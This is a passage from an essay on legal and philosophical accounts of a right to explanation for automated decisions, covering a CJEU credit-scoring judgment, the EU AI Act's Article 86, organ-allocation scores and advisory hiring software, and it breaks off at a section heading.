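The Court of Justice began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which differs between languages. Some versions call for useful information and others for relevant or important information. The English version uses the word "logic", while the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles". The Court treated these meanings as complementary and held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result.

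The "principles" the company has to explain are the ones it actually applied, whether or not they were good ones. If it marked people down for living in certain districts, it would have to tell CK so, but it wouldn't have to show her that this was sensible or fair.

The word "actually" helps her more, because it requires the explanation to be faithful. If the refusal was based on a different assessment from the one she had seen, the company had to explain how it had produced that other assessment. She could also demand a copy of it.

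The Court required an explanation that is concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The company had to let CK understand which of her personal data it had used, and the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in those data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so the company could not have met its duty just by sending her the formula on the expert's list. It also could not refuse to explain its method on the ground that it was too complicated.

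This would be a counterfactual explanation, so it belongs to the process, and the company could choose a convenient one. It might tell CK that she would have passed with a higher income, and leave out that she would also have passed if she had lived in the next district. The company's duty to make clear which data it used limits this choice, but probably doesn't remove it.

The Court came closest to the standard when it discussed the purpose of the right. For automated decisions, the main purpose is to enable people to express their view and contest the decision under Article 22, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons that led to it. In the terms used earlier, these reasons explain the decision but need not be good reasons for it. The judgment gives CK a basis for challenging the decision but does not require the company to defend it.

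### Who sees the trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where access would endanger a business or trade secret. A scoring formula could easily meet the EU's definition of a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect.

The Court of Justice held that a general exclusion of this kind is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see, but she must receive at least some information.

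At this point the company must answer to a forum that can overrule it, but the forum decides about secrecy, not the credit standard. A judge might study the formula, find that CK needs to see only part of it, and never ask whether it is a good way to choose telephone customers. The arrangement still addresses part of the Vienna court's worry about false accounts, because a judge who has the material can compare it with what the company told CK. CK did not obtain a general right to a year of other people's scores, so she may have to trust the judge's comparison.

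### Does the AI Act add anything?

Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover a decision if a person genuinely assesses the case, even if a score strongly influences the result. In 2023 the European Parliament added a wider right to the AI Act, and this right became Article 86. It applies when a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes many systems used for credit scoring, hiring, education and public benefits, and Article 86 covers everything on it except safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the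 decision.

The "main elements" in Article 86 might include what a loan officer considered besides the score, which Article 15(1)(h) doesn't obviously cover. If the officer followed the score because she was short of time, she might have to admit it, and this would still be an account of how the decision came about. Wendehorst and Dorffner observe that the SCHUFA judgment had already removed much of the need for a separate right, though they think Article 86 must reach somewhat further than Article 22 or it would be pointless. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK, who could rely on the GDPR, would gain little from it.

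It is harder to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that its staff keep up to date. The general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. The parts of the Act that matter here therefore now start at different times.

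| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification of Annex III systems as high-risk (Article 6) | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer's duty to tell people that it uses a high-risk system on them (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |

The amending regulation did not postpone Article 86, so formally the article is in force. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that it owes no explanation until then. A refused borrower could reply that Article 86 identifies those systems by reference to a list that already exists. The amending regulation doesn't settle which reading is correct.

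Until December 2027 the Act doesn't oblige the lender to tell the borrower that it used such a system, so she may not know there is anything to ask about. Under the European Parliament and Council's amended transitional rule, the Act will generally apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly. As worded, this exemption covers the whole Act except the prohibitions in Article 5. A bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged may therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 even after 2027. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by August 2030.

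### Why have a right to an explanation?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh offered a moral basis for such a right in 2022. She argued that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy, which is roughly the ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them and to pursue those interests within an institution. This interest is especially important in institutions that are hierarchical and hard to avoid. CK could have tried another telephone operator, but that operator might have bought the same score. CK would need to know the rules beforehand to plan sensibly, and afterwards to spot a mistake or complain of unfairness.

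Vredenburgh concluded that people have a right to learn which rules produced a decision and what is supposed to justify those rules. This right is wider than the one CK won. Under it, the company would have to say why it considers addresses, for example, a proper basis for judging customers, and CK could dispute its answer.

Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, adopts Vredenburgh's view that a right to explanation requires the good that explanations do to be important enough to justify the burden of providing them. She accepts that explanations can do a great deal of good by helping people judge whether a system is fair, pursue their own goals and foresee wider social harm. But she doubts whether automated systems can supply the required kind of explanation.

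Taylor accepts that a counterfactual can at least partly explain a decision, because it identifies something that made a difference, but she thinks a good explanation must also suit the situation. If a car is stolen, an engineer may want to know what forces broke the window, but a friend of the thief wants to know why he did it. In many cases, she thinks, the purposes behind a right to explanation call for the kind of answer the friend wants, which gives reasons. Such an answer is difficult, if not impossible, to get from an automated system. If so, the burden of providing one may be too heavy for there to be a right to it. She recommends judging systems by their outcomes instead, and cites New York City's rules on automated hiring, which rely partly on audits.

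CK's case weakens this argument in one respect. Taylor distinguishes systems that their owners keep secret from systems that even their designers do not understand. The Vienna court's expert expected to find a formula with definite factors and intervals, so the obstacle seems to have been secrecy. A formula has no reasons, but the people who chose it presumably did, and CK could ask them her question. The argument applies more strongly to a model that learns its weights from past records. If CK asked why an address counts, the model's designers might be able to say only that it predicts missed payments, and she may not accept that as a sufficient reason. She could still ask them to defend their threshold and their choice of what to predict.

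An audit of outcomes might have shown that the company misjudged women more often than men, but it probably would not have shown that the company had sent CK an account that contradicted its own assessment.

The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further than Taylor and deny that there is a right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. In their view, the popular versions of the right are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or aimed at the wrong thing.

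CK already had a right to have wrong data corrected and rights against discrimination, so a right to an explanation may seem superfluous in her case. But she could hardly have used those other rights without information. The Court of Justice similarly described access to one's data as necessary for correcting or erasing them and for claiming compensation. The charge that the right to an explanation has the wrong aim is harder to answer if CK, like the refused loan applicant, objects to the standard itself.

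### Does the GDPR already require a justification?

The legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri argued in 2021 that European law requires a company to justify its system's decisions. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and to be able to demonstrate that they do. Article 35 requires them to assess risky processing in advance, including whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The right to contest a decision would also achieve little if nobody had to defend it. Malgieri therefore thought a company should produce a statement showing why its system is not unfair, discriminatory or unlawful.

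Tajouri and colleagues read the legislation differently. They find that the GDPR does not explicitly require justification. They note that the AI Act uses the language of accountability, which is closely related to justification in legal theory, but does not use the word "justification". They regard this as a gap in the law, or at least an ambiguity.

Much of the disagreement disappears once a justification owed to the regulator is distinguished from one owed to the person affected. A data protection authority can order a company to hand over any information the authority needs for its work, and it can demand that the company demonstrate fairness, as the law requires. CK can rely on Article 15(1)(h), which the 2025 judgment interprets as a right to an explanation of procedure and principles. So Malgieri has a good case that the company owes its regulator a justification, but it is much less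 clear that the company owes one to CK. Even the regulator would assess the system against the principles of data protection law, which do not specify how much risk a telephone company should accept.

### When the claimant understands the score and rejects it

Suppose the company finally tells CK, truthfully, that her sex, address and age all lowered her score. She understands the explanation but thinks none of the three should count. The law treats her objection to each one differently.

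Her strongest complaint is sex discrimination. Austria's Equal Treatment Act forbids direct and indirect discrimination on grounds of sex or ethnicity in publicly available goods and services, which would ordinarily include telephone contracts. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that a claimant need only show that discrimination is credible. The company must then prove that another motive was more likely decisive, or that it had a legally valid justification. Here the law does require the company to defend the standard, and the company loses if it cannot.

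Her address is a less certain ground. If it serves as a proxy for ethnicity, she may be able to claim indirect discrimination. Otherwise she might turn to the AI Act's ban on social scoring, which covers, among other things, systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics if the rating leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that a credit check may break the ban if it uses factors with no real bearing on creditworthiness. Their example is marking people down for having many mobile telephone contracts, when such people are often managing contracts for children or dependent relatives. They see the use of "good" and "problematic" districts as similar, and say that both practices are common. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, a practice is normally permissible if it complies with the specific law of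 its sector.

CK's protection against age discrimination depends largely on whether CK is asking to borrow money. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive forbids discrimination against borrowers on many grounds, including age, disability and property. It also requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and forbids them to take it from social networks. The refused loan applicant could use these rules to challenge a lender that judged her by her use of capital letters. A plain telephone contract may well fall outside the directive, and the Equal Treatment Act's rules on goods and services do not cover age.

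CK could also argue that the automated decision was itself unlawful. The company would then need to show that one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied, and that it had not used sensitive data, such as health data, without proper authority. Showing this would not establish that the decision applied a good standard.

Winning on any of these grounds might not get her the contract. Wendehorst and Dorffner say that after an unlawful credit check, a claimant is first entitled to a new, lawful one. She can claim the loan itself, or compensation for a financial loss, only if a lawful check would have produced a different result. They think there are good arguments for making the lender prove that the result would have been the same.

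Compensation for the insult of a wrong score is harder still to obtain. In a 2025 case about the German bank Quirin Privatbank, the Court of Justice held that damages under the GDPR can cover feelings such as worry or annoyance after an unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The claimant must prove that she had those feelings and that they had negative consequences for her. Austrian law does not normally guarantee compensation for such harm where a lender has merely used irrelevant factors, and Wendehorst and Dorffner recommend changing the law.

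CK might accept that every factor is relevant and lawful but still think it wrong to demand a good credit score for a contract worth 10 euros a month, given how hard it is to live without a telephone. None of these laws addresses that objection. If Article 22 applies, she can raise it with a member of the company's staff, who may consider it carefully and still refuse her the contract.

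## A place in the kidney queue: can a decision be justified without being explained?

CK won the right to an explanation of her credit score, but the company did not have to defend the score. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu think a defence matters more to people in her position. In *Justifiability and AI* they argue that an organisation can justify an automated decision even when nobody can explain how its system reached it.

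Babic, Cohen and Savulescu's main example is Tom, who needs a kidney. There aren't enough kidneys for everyone, and an automated system has placed him fairly low in the queue. When Tom asks why, the hospital could use one of the usual explanation methods to tell him which features counted most against him. They think this would disappoint him in two ways. The method is supposed to show what led the system to its decision (a motivating reason), but in their view it describes only a simpler stand-in for the model. (Others are more hopeful about such methods.) It also doesn't give him a good normative reason, because a technical procedure for approximating a model does not reliably pick out what is morally relevant.

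On this view, Tom should get a moral argument about his place in the queue, and nobody would need to trace the model's calculations. The argument would cover how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. It might also set limits, such as a rule that his race and religion must not count, whatever the consequences. People would have to supply this argument, because facts about past cases cannot determine which moral principle should come first.

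Finally, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if it remains unexplained. Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works, so people can trust something they don't understand. Understanding does not guarantee trust either. A simple, published rule for allocating kidneys might weigh all the right factors properly but also cut a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Nobody should trust such a rule, even though everyone could understand it.

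The comparison with paracetamol supports only part of this conclusion. A trial can measure whether a painkiller relieves pain, which is what everyone wants from it. A trial of a kidney system could measure deaths on the waiting list or years of life gained, but someone would first have to decide how much each matters. Testing can therefore show that the system reliably meets its standard, but the standard itself needs a separate justification.

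### An appeal court and a bribed judge

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu compare their approach with that of an American appeal court. The court normally accepts the facts as the trial judge found them and asks whether she made a legal error. It examines the reasons in her written opinion. She may be a former prosecutor who is too inclined to believe the police, but the court doesn't investigate that, and she may not know her own motives. Several lines of legal reasoning can also lead to the same ruling. On this view, a ruling should be judged by whether it is justifiable.

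In a footnote they allow an exception for extreme cases, such as evidence that the judge took a bribe. This exception is a bigger problem for the analogy than its place in a footnote suggests. Suppose a judge takes a bribe to rule for a landlord and then writes an opinion that any honest judge could have signed. The tenant, like the litigant whose judge ruled from prejudice, has a serious complaint however good the stated reasons are, because the judge would have ruled against him even if the tenant's case had been the better one.

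One could reply that the bribe corrupted the process, and Babic, Cohen and Savulescu do allow a justification to rest on the process as well as the outcome. But then someone has to find out at least enough about what produced the ruling to rule out a bribe. A kidney system needs the same kind of check, because someone could alter it to favour one hospital's patients without changing Tom's place in the queue.

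The analogy has another weakness. A trial judge writes her own opinion, and lawyers in later cases can hold her to it. A black-box model writes no opinion, so hospital staff would have to work out the reasons for Tom's place afterwards, and their account would be more like a lawyer's brief than a judgment. American courts are stricter about such after-the-fact reasons when they review government agencies. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) cites the Supreme Court's 1943 *Chenery* decision, under which a court may uphold an agency's action only on grounds the agency relied on when it acted.

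A similar rule for transplants would stop an authority from defending Tom's place with a principle it had thought of only after he complained. The authority would need records of what it had designed the system to do and why, but it would not have to explain every calculation.

### Checking the queue

To show what an unjustified decision looks like, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu describe a queue of 100 patients. Fifty are white, between 51 and 60 years old and in poor health. The other 50 are black, between 21 and 30 and in good health. The system gives the first 50 places to the white patients, and Tom, who is black, is in 57th place. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this.

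They consider one defence, that the system assigned the places at random. Some people would call a lottery fair whatever order it produced, although Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think it would usually be the wrong way to allocate organs. This defence depends on a lottery having actually produced the queue. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 of the 100 places go to white patients, and only one of them puts all the white patients first. A fair lottery would therefore produce this queue about once in 10²⁹ draws, so Tom would have excellent grounds for doubting anyone who told him one had taken place.

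A more plausible defence is that the sickest patients go first. Since all the white patients are in poor health and all the black patients are in good health, that rule could produce this queue. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu don't discuss this possibility for Tom, but they give a similar example in which doctors treat the sickest influenza patients first and turn out to be four times as likely to refuse a black patient as a white one. The imbalance doesn't undermine the rule if the white patients really are sicker, but it may well do so if the doctors are failing to recognise illness in black patients. To find out which is true of his own queue, Tom would need to know how the system measured sickness.

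The rule that race must never count raises the same difficulty, because it restricts what may influence a decision. Even if Tom's place in the queue is reasonable, the system may have broken the rule. An auditor could change the race recorded in his file, check whether his place changes, and then test for proxies such as his postcode. Each result would be a counterfactual explanation, so the auditor would be justifying the decision partly by explaining it.

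The red sports car example also shows that an auditor who looks only at results might miss a problem that anyone reading the rule would spot immediately. Suppose half of all patients get a kidney within a year and the rule reduces this to 45 per cent for owners of red sports cars. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need the records of about 800 owners to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If ten owners joined the queue each year, collecting those records would take 80 years, and the auditor would first have to think of checking cars.

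### When the stated reason is not the real one

Tajouri and colleagues call a justification "strategic" when it replaces the true reasons with ones the recipient will find acceptable. The employer that hired only from an affluent neighbourhood, supposedly to help the local economy, gave a strategic justification. A critic can sometimes expose such an employer without knowing its motives. If the employer wanted to help the local economy, it should also welcome applicants from a poorer district just as close.

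But suppose there is no poorer district nearby. The stated reason then fits every decision the employer has made, and the employer differs from an honest firm with the same policy only in its motive. If someone built cheap housing next door, the honest firm would start hiring people who lived there, while this employer would probably redraw its boundary.

Motives therefore matter even to someone who cares only about results, because they help predict later decisions. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) describes a chess player who moves a piece to make the board look more balanced and happens to find the best move. That success is no reason to trust the player's advice on the next move. Similarly, a good defence of Tom's place gives little assurance that the system will place the next patient well, unless the defence is connected to how the system works.

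A justification can be honest even if it cites a reason that played no part in the original decision. Tajouri and colleagues accept that a system's operator may defend it by citing a norm its designers never had in mind, provided the system complies with that norm. For example, a hospital might adopt an allocation rule to save money and later discover that it also saves lives. Saving lives is a good reason to keep the rule, and the hospital misleads people only if it says or implies that this was the aim all along.

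Babic, Cohen and Savulescu are alert to this danger. They say that a misleading account is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads, and they reject justifications whose purpose is to placate people. They also consider what should happen if doctors switch from treating the sickest patients to treating the poorest because the first policy produced a racial imbalance. At the very least, the doctors should say openly that they switched and why. These are sensible demands, but enforcing them requires evidence of what the doctors were really doing. (Language models raise a similar problem when their stated defence differs from their reasoning.)

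### Which decisions need an explanation?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu present their theory as developing Robbins's view that decisions need explaining, rather than the people or systems that make them. Robbins expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but accepts "I don't know" when she suddenly starts dancing. He would judge a system that checks photographs of moles for cancer by its accuracy alone, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy. The stakes in this example are higher than he suggests, since the system might also miss a cancer.

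Robbins's conclusion conflicts with theirs, however. He thinks machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation, and a decision about who gets a kidney surely does. He holds that an adequate explanation must include the considerations that contributed to the result, and he uses the chess player to show that looking at the decision alone is not enough.

He adds that explainable machine learning involves a catch-22. People can check the considerations a model uses only if they already know which ones are acceptable, but then programmers can write those into ordinary software and nobody needs machine learning. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu reply that people may agree on the considerations without knowing how much weight each should have. A law school might decide to admit students only on their college grades and admission test scores, and use a model to find the combination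 that best identifies talent.

This reply works well for predictions. A model could learn from past transplants how much a patient's age affects survival. But no record of past transplants can establish whether three extra years of life for one patient should outweigh another patient's five extra years of waiting. People have to decide that, and they can then write down their answer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Kidney Offering Scheme*, for example, divides patients into two tiers. The first contains patients who are especially hard to match or have waited at least seven years, and ranks them by those two factors. The second ranks everyone else by a points score. A patient in Tom's position could find out his tier and dispute the reasons for it.

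Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also wants final decisions to be explainable but leaves more room for opaque systems. He points out that a person may accept every fact in her file and still dispute the reasoning, which she cannot learn from the data and error rates alone.

Part of his case is procedural, so it does not depend on explanations improving results. Drawing on other philosophers, he argues that a fair procedure gives people a hearing even if it would not change the outcome, and that people need to understand decisions to keep control of their own lives. If a hospital published its system's goals, performance and biases, that would help Tom object to the system as a whole but not to a mistake about him.

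Buijsman proposes keeping opaque AI at some distance from the final decision. In one of his examples, a system for suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and further tests, and the doctor bases her diagnosis on the test results, so she can explain it. In another, a health insurer's system approves some claims automatically, and an employee assesses the rest without AI.

The insurer's method would not work for kidneys. Approving one person's claim gives other claimants little to complain about, but giving a kidney to one patient means refusing it to others, who might contest the decision. The sepsis system is a better model. AI could suggest tests that give doctors a more accurate picture of each patient, while a published rule determines the order of the queue.

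Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite being hard to oversee, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate one. Tom might then have to choose between a better chance of survival and a decision someone could explain to him. Many patients would reasonably choose the better chance of survival, but they would be relying on someone else's view of what counts as a better result.

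### A liver score that favoured older patients

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu define justifiability as having a "sufficiently acceptable ethical justification" for the way a system distributes expected benefits and harms. They do not equate this with majority approval, since slavery was wrong no matter how many people supported it. Like Binns, they favour adjusting principles and intuitions to each other, and they leave open how to balance competing moral theories. A patient who rejects the balance between need, benefit and age would at least receive reasons he could criticise. Their theory doesn't specify who must answer the criticism, or when the balance should change.

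British liver patients have had a real dispute of this kind. In 2018 the UK began offering many donated livers to adults according to a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the aims are to gain more years of life from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes simulations, run before the change, that compared the existing system with rules based on need, utility and benefit. In these simulations, the benefit rule reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life across the population.

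The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two statistical models behind it, one for survival on the waiting list and the other for survival after a transplant. In essence, over a period of five years,

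benefit = predicted days alive with a transplant − predicted days alive without one

In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants did not worsen, so it was a success by its own standard.

Patients objected anyway. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) is a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one of which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. The statement quotes a 2024 study in which Attia and colleagues modelled the scores of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. Standard measures of disease severity were the same in the two age groups they compared, but the scores were very different.

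| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The scores differ slightly from what subtraction would give because each figure is a separate median. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become urgent cases before an offer was likely.

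The five-year limit is one cause. Suppose a transplant would give a young patient 25 years of life and an older patient 12, and that without it each would live for the median time in the table. If only the first five years count, the young patient gains about 2.6 years and the older one 4.3, so the older patient goes first. If every year counts, the gains are 22.6 and 11.3 years and the order reverses. The 25 and 12 years are invented, but they show that the time limit can decide who gets a liver. The designers set the limit because they lacked longer-term data when they set up the scheme.

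People could well accept "give the liver to the patient who will benefit most" as a justification without realising that it would favour patients over 60. They needed an account of how the score treated different patients before they could decide whether they accepted its standard. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu might answer that examining the distribution of livers would have been enough. They would be partly right, because monitoring the scheme did lead to a correction for an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. But a distribution that favours older patients could mean that they benefit more, that the time limit hides the benefit to younger patients, or that the predictions are wrong. Attia and colleagues thought that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data might have made the predictions less accurate.

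The charities also objected that the score counts days alive, whatever those days are like. Making the score more accurate could not fix this. One patient who waited more than three years had become too ill to work or do much except sleep on the sofa. PSC Support and the other organisations asked for quality of life to count, and for independent experts to review the calculation and publish it in a form patients could understand.

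An official review accepted much of this, according to PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* (2025). It recommended that a revised scheme take quality of life into account and not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. PSC Support considers the tool essential to appeals, because patients can hardly challenge scores they can't see or understand. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* later announced that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would follow. PSC Support had said that changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

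A recent dispute about heart transplants in the UK involved a rule with no complicated score. Children came behind adults in the queue for a heart from any donor aged 16 or over. Doctors and families protested that children were waiting five times as long as adults. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. The families had understood the old rule, but they got it changed because they did not accept it.

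## Advice to professionals: does an explanation give the user reasons?

A professional who gets advice from an automated system must decide whether to follow it and then answer for the result, whereas patients and their families have to live with decisions that other people make. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) explore the professional's problem in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* through Herbert, a fictional human resources manager filling a senior post.

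Herbert has read the top ten applications and would put April, a black woman, among the best three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and some work experience abroad. The company's software leaves her out of its top three and gives no explanation. A trustworthy watchdog has accredited the software as reliable, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden faults. This one may be biased against black women. Or its ranking may reflect a pattern that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would be a reason not to hire her. Herbert can't tell which, and his own reasons are not strong enough to settle the matter. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whatever he decides.

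### Is Herbert responsible?

They also conclude that Herbert would not be directly responsible for the decision, in the sense of deserving praise or blame for it. People are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Suppose a woman turns on a light and, with no way of knowing it, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for flicking the switch but not directly responsible for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows he is rejecting April, but if the ranking reflects a hidden bias, he is also discriminating against her without being able to know it. Perhaps nobody could then be blamed for the wrong done to April.

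An explanation could change this even if the software never used race directly. If Herbert learned that an applicant's university, hobbies and postcode had counted most against her, he might notice that the university was historically black and the neighbourhood mostly black. He could then check how the software had rated similar candidates.

Baum and colleagues argue that cases like Herbert's matter even if managers and software usually agree, because advice is useful mainly when it might change someone's mind. If Herbert can act on the software's advice only when he already agrees with it, the company gains nothing by giving it to him.

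The argument may excuse Herbert too easily, though. He knows the software could be biased, and following advice he can't check puts April's interests at risk. Ignoring the advice would put the company's interests at risk instead. But he could tell his employer that he needs a system whose advice he can check, and he might deserve blame if he never did.

Herbert could also compare the software's track record with his own. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes helps, but the two records may be equally good, and a record is hard to establish in hiring because a company seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done. People also make poor use of such figures. Buijsman describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which some participants learned that a model was 95 per cent accurate and others that it was 60 per cent accurate. The first group agreed with the model 81 per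 cent of the time and the second group 75 per cent, a much smaller difference than the one in accuracy.

### Comparing reasons

Baum and colleagues think Herbert needs to compare his reasons with the software's. These may differ over a fact, such as how much experience April has, which Herbert can look up. They may also rest on the same facts but differ over how those facts bear on the decision.

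In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and both Herbert and the software have this information. Neither gives April any credit for having gone to Yale. The software also treats the bribe as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert, who has few morals in this version, counts the bribe in her favour because it suggests that she comes from a rich and well-connected family.

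A counterfactual explanation might tell Herbert that the software would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe. This would not tell him whether the bribe cancelled the value of the degree, counted against April in its own right, or did both. Someone could find out by changing the details in her file. Suppose the software gives these scores to applicants who are otherwise identical:

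| | No bribe | Bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Went to Yale | 60 | 45 |
| Went to an ordinary university | 50 | 45 |

Without a bribe, going to Yale is worth 10 points. With a bribe it is worth nothing, so the bribe cancels the degree. The bribe also costs an applicant from an ordinary university five points, so it counts against her in its own right. (The scores are invented, and real systems use far more information.)

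Herbert could now decide that the software is right about integrity and reject April, or he could overrule it because it does not account for the value of rich relatives. Baum and colleagues hold that he would be responsible for his decision either way. The explanation would therefore make it fair to blame Herbert for a bad decision, but it would not prevent one.

### Does the software have reasons?

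The scores show how the software responds to certain facts, but philosophers disagree about whether such facts are the software's reasons. On the usual view, an agent must see a motivating reason as favouring the action. Baum and colleagues use a looser, functional definition that does not require awareness and counts information as one of a system's motivating reasons if it plays a certain role in determining the output. Where nobody can trace that role directly, they would build a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar cases, and attribute reasons to the simpler system.

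Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, reaches a similar conclusion through the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating something as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires, because this makes its behaviour easier to predict. The usual example is a chess computer, whose moves a player can predict fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without studying its circuits.

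Zerilli applies the idea to a network that assigns risk scores to prisoners seeking parole. Suppose it has learned, among other things, to rate a prisoner as high-risk if the offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and the prisoner is over 21. Anyone who knows this "belief" can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 will get a low risk score. Researchers likewise found that they could predict the output of one American risk tool from just an offender's age and number of previous convictions, although the tool used 137 variables.

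Zerilli argues that an explanation of this kind often gives people enough to assess a decision if it is brief and reliably predicts the system's behaviour. He mentions a well-known image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. People who know this can see that the classifier labels animals as wolves for a bad reason. He also argues that people accept explanations of this kind from each other. For example, if a council bans tall buildings to protect a recreation area, people accept that explanation without asking for scans of the councillors' brains.

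*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* denies that human and automated decisions are equally opaque. At least one important difference is that giving a reason in public puts the councillors under pressure to act on it again, while a summary of a network puts no such pressure on the network. Residents can object if the councillors approve a tower beside the next park.

Zerilli claims only that explanations of this kind "purport to justify" a decision. Someone who knows the standards of the field must judge whether they succeed, and sometimes even an expert can't. For example, a system might predict that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. Asthma seems an absurd reason to expect recovery until one learns that doctors treat these patients more aggressively. If nobody knows the fact that would make sense of a prediction, Zerilli accepts that a doctor may understand the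 system's grounds perfectly well and still not know how to assess them.

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) rejects both accounts. He divides theories of motivating reasons into two families and argues that neither fits a black-box model.

On theories of the first kind, an agent's reasons depend on the states that cause or dispose it to act. Those states must somehow involve a normative attitude, meaning that the agent takes a consideration to count in favour of the action. Graff thinks it is unclear how anything inside a black-box model could supply this attitude. April's score may fall when the record of a bribe is added to her file, but lowering a score is not the same as judging that bribery is bad in a manager.

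On theories of the second kind, a reason explanation is an interpretation that shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever offers one must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why it matters that April might leave soon. The answers must draw on concerns and beliefs that other people can recognise. Graff holds that black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions. In his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, he adds that AI systems lack moral reasons because they don't share the human "form of life", a phrase from Wittgenstein.

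Supporters of reason explanations can best reply that Herbert only needs to know which facts affected the ranking and how, so that he can judge for himself whether they are good reasons. He could learn this from the invented scores, whether or not the software has a point of view. If he wants to know why it matters that April might leave soon, he can ask the people who chose to have the software predict how long employees would stay.

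If this reply is right, the explanations keep much of their practical value, but Graff is also right about a good deal. A human colleague who warned that April would soon leave could explain why this mattered, learn from Herbert that the post was for only two years, and withdraw the objection. A program that produces only a ranking and a list of factors cannot do that. Some philosophers, following Robert Brandom, would count a system as a rational agent if it could give reasons and ask for them. The program's list seems closer to evidence about the software, as Graff's preference for causal explanations suggests. Herbert still has to work out the normative reasons, which Babic, Cohen and Savulescu think are all that a justification needs.

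Graff also warns that talking about a system's reasons may give users false expectations and lead them to rely on the system too much, a claim that experiments could test.

### Auditors, a photocopier and a salad

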